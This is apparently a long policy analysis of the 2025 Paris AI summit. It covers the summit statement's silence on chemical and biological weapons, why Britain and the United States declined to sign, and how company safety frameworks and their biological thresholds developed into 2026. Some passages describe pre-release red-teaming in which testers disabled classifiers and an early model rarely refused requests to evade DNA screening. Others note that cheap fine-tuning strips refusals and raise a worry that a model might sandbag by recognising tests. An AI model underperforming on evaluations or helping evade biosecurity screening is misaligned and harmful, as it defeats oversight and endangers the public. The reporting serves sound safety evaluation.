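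The harshest remarks were about other dangers. Andrea Miotti of Control AI called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk" and complained that it did not mention superintelligence. An anonymous governance expert thought it "inexcusably derelict" not to prepare for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, said the draft "fails to even mention these risks", according to Free Malaysia Today's *World leaders seek elusive common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025).

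In the quoted remarks, none of these critics singled out chemical or biological weapons, even though governments had already agreed wording on them. Asking leaders to repeat a paragraph their own ministers had signed would have been a much smaller request than asking them to plan for superintelligence. After the summit, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, did note that Bletchley had recognised the danger of AI lowering the barriers to biological weapons.

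Some responses were more favourable. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public interest platform "promising", though he wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks. The commentary on eTrade for all called the shift from speculative long-term risks to immediate ones "a leap forward". That is a reasonable defence of the passages on jobs and energy, but a poor one of leaving out biological misuse, which the *International AI Safety Report* had just treated as a present concern.

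The statement was weak in general, even on disinformation, the risk that leaders did name. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the mention of disinformation but found no commitment to concrete measures.

### Who signed, and what they had signed before

Reports of the number of signatories vary, partly because the Élysée's first list mixed countries with organisations and included Estonia twice. Its 73 numbered entries covered 57 countries and 15 organisations, ranging from the UN to the AI company Hugging Face. The Élysée also said that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

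The corrected list, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), adds Cambodia, removes a duplicate entry for Estonia and drops most of the organisations. It has 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Canada published the same list. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61 countries plus the two unions, but neither of the Élysée's lists has that many countries, so 60 signatories is the better figure.

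Of the 58 states on the list, 43 had already accepted a paragraph on chemical and biological weapons in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 21 by signing it themselves and 22 as members of the EU, which had signed it. The other 15, among them China, Brazil and South Africa, had not. These figures count somewhat against a common explanation for the vagueness of the Paris text. Jessica Galissaire, an expert who knows such negotiations, told Euronews (2025) that when so many countries draft together, the search for the "smallest common denominator" often produces a weak statement.

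Fifteen objectors, or even one, could be enough to block a sentence, and China had stayed out of the Seoul text. Galissaire's point may therefore explain why leaders did not repeat the Seoul paragraph. It does not explain why they said less than the Bletchley declaration. China and Brazil, the two largest countries to which the Seoul wording would have been new, had both accepted Bletchley's reference to biotechnology and to "catastrophic" harm. The organisers could have started from that sentence, with good reason to expect both countries to agree to it again.

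## Why the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign

Six of the 27 countries whose ministers named chemical and biological weapons in Seoul are missing from the list of Paris signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada published. The absence of four of them (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey) drew little comment, and a missing name does not prove that a government objected. The other two, the United Kingdom and the United States, openly declined to sign.

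Both refusals became public on 11 February. CSIS thought the two governments had "very different reasons", though many reports treated the refusals as one event. Britain said the statement was too weak on national security, a phrase that could cover chemical and biological weapons. The United States gave no immediate reason, and journalists attributed its refusal to the statement's language on inclusion, the environment and international bodies.

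### What British officials said

The prime minister, Keir Starmer, sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, to Paris instead of going himself. When news broke that Britain had not signed, Starmer's spokesperson said discussions were continuing, according to a Reuters report carried by the cybersecurity site Teiss. Later that day Downing Street explained that Britain agreed with much of the statement but felt it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security", the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

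Other officials gave shorter explanations. A government source said the text was not strong enough on security, according to The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025). The minister responsible for AI said only that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with", as Figueiredo and Hersey reported in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (2025).

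A Downing Street spokesman said that the statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). "Opportunity" presumably meant growth and investment. If so, Britain may also have thought the text offered too little to business, which is a very different complaint from saying that it left out weapons.

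Britain did sign narrower agreements in Paris. It joined the Coalition for Sustainable AI, signed a text on AI and the workforce, and backed a statement on cybersecurity, probably the risk analysis from the French agency ANSSI, which a British agency co-signed. Since Britain already had an agreement on cybersecurity, its remaining "harder questions" may have been about other threats, but officials did not say which.

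Members of both houses of parliament kept asking why Britain had not signed. On 26 February, Lord Vallance repeated Downing Street's explanation almost word for word in a written answer on behalf of the government, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 7 March, another minister, Feryal Clark, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but that the negotiators had not been able to agree on every part. Britain had therefore tried to change the statement before rejecting it.

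Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked in the House of Lords on 29 April which words the government had wanted to remove. Vallance said he would write to her with the precise details, then spoke about the prominence of Britain's AI institute. In July, Lord Effingham received a letter from Baroness Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, that repeated the February explanation almost word for word.

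No British minister or spokesperson named chemical or biological weapons, or any other specific threat, in these explanations. The weapons did come up in press coverage of the refusal. In *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement* (2025), Sky News reporter Mickey Carroll asked what the government was so worried about that everyone else was missing. Carroll's answer came from Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, whose list of dangers included AI helping terrorists to create bioweapons. Jung was giving his own view, though a reader could easily take it for the government's reason.

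The British government's silence about weapons is some evidence that they were not the main sticking point. British officials had talked openly about AI and biological weapons since 2023, so they had no reason to avoid the subject. Naming it would also have helped them answer critics such as Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Officials may still have had biological misuse in mind, because the government had treated it as a matter of national security since before Bletchley. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell from the phrase alone.

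### Defending Bletchley or following Washington

Britain may have refused to sign because it was defending the agenda it had set at Bletchley, and some of its conduct fits that explanation. The day before the refusal, Kyle said Britain would go ahead with compulsory testing of AI models, including those of American companies, according to Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a copy of a Times report. Downing Street promised to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute within days.

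The wording of the paragraph on trust and safety did not change after the draft that Transformer leaked. If British negotiators tried to strengthen it in the last ten days or so of negotiations, they failed, and that could be a good reason not to sign.

However, Britain had previously signed texts that did not mention weapons. The declaration that leaders adopted in Seoul, at a summit Britain helped to lead, did not mention them. The Paris statement also commended the Bletchley summit by name. If Britain had been chiefly worried about Bletchley's legacy, it could have signed and then said publicly what was missing, but it did neither.

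Many observers suspected that Starmer's government refused to sign simply to avoid antagonising President Trump. The Times wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington". Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately because it wanted to stay on good terms with him. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with American partners. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that it was unclear whether Britain objected to anything in particular or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

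The British government repeatedly denied that its refusal to sign was about the United States. "This isn't about the US," a Downing Street spokesman said. The next morning the minister Alex Norris said that the government made decisions based on what was best for the British people (LBC, *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’*, 2025). Starmer's spokesperson told journalists that Downing Street was "not aware of the US reasons or position".

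That last claim is hard to believe. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) had already reported on 10 February that the United States was unlikely to sign the draft as it then stood, and Vice President JD Vance spoke in Paris before Britain confirmed its own refusal. The general denials are weak evidence, since Starmer's government would have made them whether or not they were true.

Britain's other commitments are better evidence of its motives. It joined a coalition on sustainable AI the same day, though sustainability was reportedly among the subjects Washington disliked most. Kyle also promised to test American companies' models, which was unlikely to please the White House. If Britain had only wanted to copy the Americans, it would probably have avoided both. However, joining the coalition attracted much less attention than refusing to sign the leaders' statement.

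The two explanations are compatible, and AI testing connects them. In a quotation that the Guardian later shortened, an unnamed Labour MP said Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US". The MP wanted Britain to build up its ability to regulate rather than push for regulation, and feared that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic might cut off the British institute's access to their latest models, given how "hands-off" Trump was becoming. On this view, staying close to Washington helped protect the tests Britain uses to find out what an attacker could learn from a model. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the institute, told Transformer that Britain should "strongly consider" declining to sign if the Americans declined.

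Britain probably had a real complaint about security, and the American refusal made it much easier to act on. If Britain had refused alone, it would have seriously snubbed France and been the only large Western power outside the agreement. This is a guess about motives, and the letter Vallance promised Baroness Kramer would be better evidence than officials' public statements.

### What Trump's revocation removed

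The United States refused to sign after a change of government. President Biden had signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

Biden's order dealt with biological risk partly through its definition of dangerous models. The definition covered any model that could help non-experts with CBRN weapons, even if the developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Paul Scharre explained why in a 2023 commentary for CNAS, an American think tank: training a model costs tens of millions of dollars, but modifying it afterwards often costs only a few hundred and can easily remove the refusals.

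The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to consult experts and assess how AI might increase the threat from these weapons. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as part of an effort to understand how AI could worsen or reduce biological risks. CSET pointed out that AI tools for biology depend on large datasets, such as DNA sequences and protein structures, and that the US government owns or helps to fund many of these datasets. The government therefore has some influence over the tools even if it doesn't regulate AI companies. The order also dealt with DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check that a customer is not asking for something dangerous, such as part of a pathogen.

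Trump revoked the whole order, so we can infer little from the revocation about his view of biological weapons. Vance told the summit that the administration was preparing an action plan to avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", but he was objecting to AI rules in general. Still, the White House had withdrawn its best-known instructions on AI and these weapons three weeks before Paris, and the replacement plan was not ready.

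### Who travelled to Paris

Vance led the US delegation, which also included Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had cancelled plans for staff of the US AI Safety Institute and officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security to attend. Its sources were two people close to the planning and a third who had been briefed on it. The institute and both departments did not immediately comment.

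The cancellations kept away the Americans best placed to discuss chemical and biological misuse. The institute's job was to test advanced models, and Biden had asked Homeland Security to study AI and CBRN threats. Technical staff would have had little to do during the leaders' speeches, but they could have compared test results with foreign counterparts in smaller meetings, where most discussion of frontier risks took place.

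Reuters' sources gave no reason for the change. The new administration may have kept officials at home because it had not yet decided what they should say, because it distrusted its predecessor's appointments, or because it wanted to keep safety off the agenda, which would fit Vance's speech. The delegation had some responsibility for biology, since OSTP helps set federal policy on DNA synthesis and dangerous research, but there is no sign that Parker or Krishnan went to Paris to discuss either.

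Attendance was one of the better signs of priorities at Bletchley, and in Paris it points to a clear loss of interest in using the summit for this work. It does not show that the work had stopped in Washington, because officials can test models without attending a summit.

### What Vance said about security

Vance spoke for about 15 minutes. It was his first major policy speech as vice president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. The full transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), contains no reference to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or to terrorists. Vance also did not mention the statement that his government was refusing to sign.

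He opened by announcing that his subject was "AI opportunity", not the safety theme that had given the Bletchley summit its name. He then made four points:

- American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", with the most powerful systems built in the United States on American chips.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
- AI should be free from ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool for censorship.
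- AI policy should favour workers and create jobs.

Vance raised security under the third point, saying that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He said the administration would protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He also warned governments against cheap technology from such regimes, citing 5G equipment and security cameras.

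In these passages, Vance was talking about rival governments, above all China, which he did not name. A broad reading could include biological weapons, since a hostile state might use a stolen model to develop them. The ministers in Seoul, however, had worried about non-state actors, who may need only an ordinary chatbot account or a model that anyone can download. Export controls and better protection against theft do little to restrict either. Vance used the word "misuse" once, in a sentence about adversaries, and did not discuss what a member of the public might do with an American model.

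The only actual weapon Vance mentioned in his speech was the sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French nobleman who fought in the American Revolution. Vance, who had held the sabre, said weapons like it were dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. He compared AI to the sabre and concluded that holding back would endanger the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun.

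Vance's comparison of AI to a sabre leaves out the problem that had worried participants at the earlier summits. Only one person can hold a sabre, and its owner can lock it up, whereas millions of people can use a model at once, and a developer that publishes the weights cannot control who uses it. Anyone who accepts Vance's premise that the danger depends on who holds the tool has a reason to care about thresholds and testing, because they help a developer decide what it can safely make available to everyone.

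Near the end of his speech, Vance said that his argument did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He was also suspicious of the people who raised such concerns. When a large company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The French commission on AI had expressed much the same suspicion a year earlier. Vance's view of risk was closer to his hosts' than the US refusal to sign suggests, and CSIS also thought that his government agreed with Macron's shift of emphasis towards opportunity and investment.

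### What Washington reportedly wanted removed

The United States gave no official explanation, so reporters inferred its objections. Hallam, in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), a report for the German broadcaster DW, drew them from Vance's speech, including his attacks on European rules for social media and privacy. An analysis in Worldcrunch described the refusal as part of a wider rejection of multilateral diplomacy, since Trump had already withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Tennison was not surprised that the administration rejected a text about inclusive and sustainable AI.

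According to RUSI's commentary, The Times reported on 10 February that the United States had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The next day it reported that Washington had pushed to remove language about AI being inclusive, sustainable and in line with international frameworks.

The final statement does not contradict The Times's account. It discusses the UN and the environment at length, and its title contains the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". All of this was already in the draft of 30 January. If Washington asked for this language to be removed, France kept it, and an American refusal to sign would be the expected result.

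Neither the final statement nor the January draft mentions existential risk, so an American demand in the final days would not explain its absence. The administration could have objected to it earlier, between 20 and 30 January, when it had just taken office. A simpler explanation is that the French left it out themselves, since Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, had publicly dismissed the subject. The second Times report does not list existential risk among the American objections.

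None of these reports says that Washington asked for chemical or biological weapons to be left out. An American warning about existential risk might have made the drafters wary of mentioning any catastrophic danger, but the Trump administration is hard to blame even indirectly, because drafting had begun by mid-December and Axios reported that the Biden administration had contributed to the text. The Biden administration had included these weapons in its executive order and had signed the ministers' paragraph in Seoul. Either it did not ask for similar wording in the Paris text, or it asked and did not get it.

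### Refusing to sign as a measure of concern

The US refusal to sign is therefore almost no evidence about how the administration viewed the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Its reported objections were to other subjects, and it would probably also have rejected a statement that repeated the Seoul paragraph but kept the language on inclusion and the UN. The cancelled trips and Vance's speech are better evidence, because the administration controlled both and used neither to bring up the danger.

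The British refusal is slightly better evidence of continuing concern, because the government at least complained about security. It would be much better evidence if Britain had proposed wording on weapons and France had rejected it. Clark's answer does not rule that out, but she did not describe the text Britain had wanted.

Signing the Paris statement also does not show that a state had decided biological weapons no longer mattered. Forty-three of the signatories had earlier accepted the Seoul paragraph, directly or through the EU, and many of them presumably signed in Paris because the text was harmless and France had asked them to.

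Although the American government refused to sign the summit's declaration, it still took biological risk seriously. Three months later, in May 2025, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ordered stricter enforcement of the rules on dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful or more contagious. It also gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to revise or replace the government's 2024 framework for screening DNA orders. The order was mainly about laboratories and their suppliers, so it is no substitute for a policy on what chatbots may tell people. But an attacker who gets good advice from a chatbot may still need to buy DNA, and screening can stop them whichever chatbot they used.

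## The company safety frameworks due in Paris

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Governments could check this more easily than any other work left over from Seoul, because they only had to see whether each company had published a framework. The commitments did not mention chemical or biological weapons, but almost every published framework covered them.

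### Who had published by the deadline

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks. A copy in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* shows that Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit. Meta did not publish its framework until 3 February 2025, and Microsoft followed on 8 February, two days before the Paris summit opened.

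The table combines those dates with the comparison in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The last column describes the frameworks as of December 2025, after several companies had revised theirs.

| Signatory | Framework published | Chemical and biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023, second version October 2024 | CBRN, with thresholds |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Biological and chemical, with thresholds (all of CBRN until April 2025) |
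| Google DeepMind | May 2024, second version February 2025 | CBRN, with a threshold |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Chemical and biological, with thresholds |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | CBRN, with thresholds |
| Amazon, xAI | By March 2025 | CBRN, with thresholds |
| G42, Magic | By March 2025 | Biological only, with thresholds |
| Naver, Nvidia | By March 2025 | Listed as a risk, without a capability threshold |
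| Cohere | By March 2025 | Not covered |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents that METR does not count | – |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None by December 2025 | – |

METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, according to a copy of its text in Longterm Wiki's *METR's analysis of 12 companies*, and the same twelve in December. Eight of the twenty signatories had therefore still not done what they promised. Only two of the eight had published anything. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

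Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological weapons and nine cover chemical ones. Cohere's, the only one that omits biological weapons, concentrates on dangers such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discrimination. Biological misuse was therefore a mainstream concern in the industry in the same weeks that the leaders' statement left it out.

A company can publish a framework without meeting the whole commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. Ten had not fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Meta and xAI, although METR counts both as having published. Six of the sixteen got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, but credited several, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic,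 for dealing specifically with biological weapons.

### No session to review them

The French organisers had promised to take stock of the companies' commitments at the summit, but there is no sign of a session for this in the official programme.

On 7 February, OpenAI posted *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a progress report written with the summit in mind. The company said it assessed its models for several kinds of danger, including CBRN threats, and scored each one before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that score was "high" or lower. OpenAI also reported that the British and American AI safety institutes had tested two of its models, and said it would publish a revised framework with refined thresholds later in the year.

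Ministers could have started a review from this document by asking how OpenAI distinguished "medium" from "high" in biology, or what it planned to change. They could also have asked the companies without a framework when they would publish one. This would have been awkward for the hosts, because Mistral, the best-known French signatory, had not published one.

Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, a commentary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, thought the emphasis on AI's benefits in Paris put the future of the commitments in doubt. The governments that had obtained the commitments did not check them at the summit as planned, so the checking fell to non-profits like METR and the Midas Project, which have no power over the companies. But the lack of a review does not seem to have stopped companies from publishing their frameworks. Meta and Microsoft met the deadline even though the summit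 programme, by then public, gave them little reason to expect questions.

### What the thresholds mean

Four of the frameworks show how differently companies defined the point at which a model becomes too helpful. These are the definitions that METR quoted in December 2025, in plainer words:

- Microsoft has four levels. A model is "medium" if it gives some help to an expert working on a known CBRN threat. It is "high" if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education who is working on a known threat, or to an expert working on a new one. It becomes "critical" if it makes a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and use, or helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.
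- OpenAI has two levels. A model is "high" if it gives meaningful help to a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is "critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do the whole job with laboratory equipment and no human help.
- Google DeepMind has one CBRN level for misuse. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough help to increase the expected harm on a severe scale.
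- Meta starts from outcomes, such as small groups with little skill gaining access to known weapons. A model is "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios that lead to such an outcome. If Meta cannot reduce the risk, it stops development.

All four companies are trying to measure uplift, so their results depend heavily on what they compare the model with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. These baselines are sensible because they stay fixed. If a company compared each model with the previous year's chatbots, every new model might seem to add only a little, and none would cross the threshold even as the total help available to an attacker grew.

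Meta's word "uniquely" may allow this problem. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own model enabled nothing unique. In April 2026, Meta revised its framework so that a model also reaches the critical level if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario.

The companies also set different thresholds for harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These figures describe the disasters the companies want to prevent, so an outsider cannot tell from them which test results would lead a company to add safeguards.

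That gap is the main weakness of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18%, while a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%.

Some of the vagueness is hard to avoid. Nobody can run a realistic test of whether a beginner could make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so companies have to judge from substitutes such as exam questions and laboratory planning tasks. Microsoft defended its qualitative thresholds by saying that methods for assessing these risks were still developing. This explains why a company might not commit to a fixed test score, but it doesn't justify failing to explain how the company reached a decision.

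### The first decisions in 2025

The frameworks began to affect products within months of the summit. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. It was the first model released under that standard, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company had begun preparing while its previous model was still below the threshold, because it expected later models to come closer to it.

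Anthropic had applied Level 2 to all its earlier models, training them to refuse dangerous CBRN requests and protecting their weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 protections have to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. A model met the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them.

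Anthropic's policy required the stricter protections unless the company could determine that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below this threshold. The company could no longer determine that, though it had not established that the model had reached the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the system's safety tests, announced that OpenAI would treat the launch as "high" in biology and chemistry and apply the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary. It took the same precaution with the reasoning version of its next main model, GPT-5.

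The decision had been developing for some time. METR notes that OpenAI had already rated two models "medium" because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. OpenAI had also tested deep research, a tool it was introducing around the time of the summit, and concluded that versions without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. The company put this in writing after the summit, but its staff were evidently working on the question while the leaders met.

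Like the French commission on AI a year earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had no proof of the danger, but the two companies added safeguards to keep in place until they could rule it out. Before the Paris summit, Bengio had urged governments to take the same precaution.

The safeguards slow down or turn away paying customers, including biologists with legitimate questions. This is a reason to doubt that companies call their models dangerous just to advertise them. That suspicion may be partly right, though, since a company that warns of a model's power is also praising it.

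Anthropic and OpenAI had written frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they might well have acted in 2025 without any international commitment. The summits' influence is clearer on Meta and Microsoft, which published their frameworks just before the deadline.

### The leading models of late 2026

By late 2026 the two companies were saying that their best models had reached the lower threshold, not just that they might have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, puts the underlying model at CB-1, the level at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

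Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next level, CB-2. A model would reach CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser restrictions, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations and individuals it has vetted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company kept this arrangement for version 5.2, released on 9 November, and biomedical researchers can apply for access through a verification programme.

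OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers separate tests for the "high" and "critical" biological thresholds. OpenAI determined that both models met the "high" threshold, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz doubted that they deserved a "critical" rating in biology, but he was not confident. The models' scores had fallen slightly on the easier biological tests and risen a little on the harder ones. He worried that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

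SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, also tested GPT-6.2 Astra for about two and a half weeks before its release. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and adds separate programs, called classifiers, that screen conversations. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how testers switched off the classifiers in an early version and asked for help with evading screening. That version rarely refused, unlike earlier models. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request.

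Customers would not have encountered this weakness, because versions with all the safeguards switched on consistently refused. It still mattered, because a second layer of protection is there in case the first fails. The episode is a good example of what a framework can achieve when a company gives outsiders access early enough to change the product. SecureBio found no clear increase in biological ability over earlier models.

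These are two of the most careful companies, and an attacker can choose any model. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence on nine leading developers up to June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had signed the Seoul commitments but still had no framework, sixteen months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers that had not signed, had none either. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have accepted Chinese industry commitments that include assessing the risk of misuse "in frontier fields", but these are not a policy for each company's own models.

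Mistral defended itself in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), arguing that the institute's grades penalised open models and that Mistral's business customers could add the safety controls they needed. It also warned against letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

The warning about concentrated power is reasonable, but the rest of the defence does not address biological misuse. A hospital or bank will add controls to an open model, but someone who wants a weapon will not. A company that releases open models can also still write a safety framework. Meta's framework covers several kinds of release, including open release, and sets out how the company should assess a model before deciding how to release it.

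### Can companies weaken the frameworks at will?

The Seoul commitments allowed companies to revise their own frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists seven new versions of Anthropic's policy since the summit. Some frameworks had escape clauses from the start. In February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, and Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable".

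Of the commitments in the frameworks, the promise to halt development has weakened most. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, four of the eight companies behind those frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The institute's reviewers asked Anthropic in particular to reverse the change it had made in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy.

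Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so their grades partly reflect their outlook. It is easier to establish whether a company has withdrawn a written pledge. The retreat matters because the promise to stop was the strongest in the Seoul text. If a future model could help an expert design a new biological weapon and nobody knew how to make it safe, a company that pauses only when its rivals do might carry on.

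The provisions on biology have held up better. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion and dropped nuclear and radiological threats from the weapons category, but it kept biological and chemical ones. According to its announcement, OpenAI also added a report on safeguards to inform release decisions. Its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes recommendations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leaders to reject these recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power.

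The revision also replaced the release rule that OpenAI had described just before Paris. The old rule required a model to score "medium" or lower after safeguards. Under the new one, OpenAI releases a "high" model once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The two rules could lead to the same decision, but the new one makes it more obvious that the decision depends on OpenAI's judgement of its own safeguards.

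Even a model that reaches the top level can still be released. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "critical" in any category, which was cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful use and tighter security inside the company. If a model reached "critical" in biology, OpenAI would probably also try to release it with more safeguards.

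Anthropic has changed its biological thresholds too. The upper one used to cover models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, and now covers models that could replace rare experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. On 1 September the company judged that its latest model did not reach the upper threshold. Thresholds are supposed to be fixed in advance, and each change makes it harder for outsiders to compare one model's result with the next. This does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to let the model pass, and the new definition may be no less strict than the old one.

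Companies can also adjust the safeguards themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic wanted the model to stop refusing harmless questions. The model still refused work that could serve both medicine and weapons, in fields such as virology and toxicology. If the blocked requests really were harmless, the change helped many biologists and did not reduce safety. Outsiders can do little to check this, because publishing exactly what the filters catch would help people get around them.

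Since the Paris summit, the European Union and California have begun requiring large developers to have such a framework, which gives some of these promises legal backing. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents for the regulators in response. When OpenAI (2026) published its version in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices the law does not require. OpenAI can still drop those practices without breaking the law.

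## The side events where biological risk was discussed

According to CSIS, around 100 smaller meetings surrounded the summit over about ten days, some organised by the French government and others independently. At least two dealt mainly with biological risk, both held on 11 February, the day the leaders met at the Grand Palais. Other meetings that week continued unfinished work from Seoul, including thresholds, the companies' safety frameworks and the *International AI Safety Report*. Biology was a minority interest at the side events too, and CSIS noted that those on frontier AI paid particular attention to loss of control.

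### The workshop on biological risk

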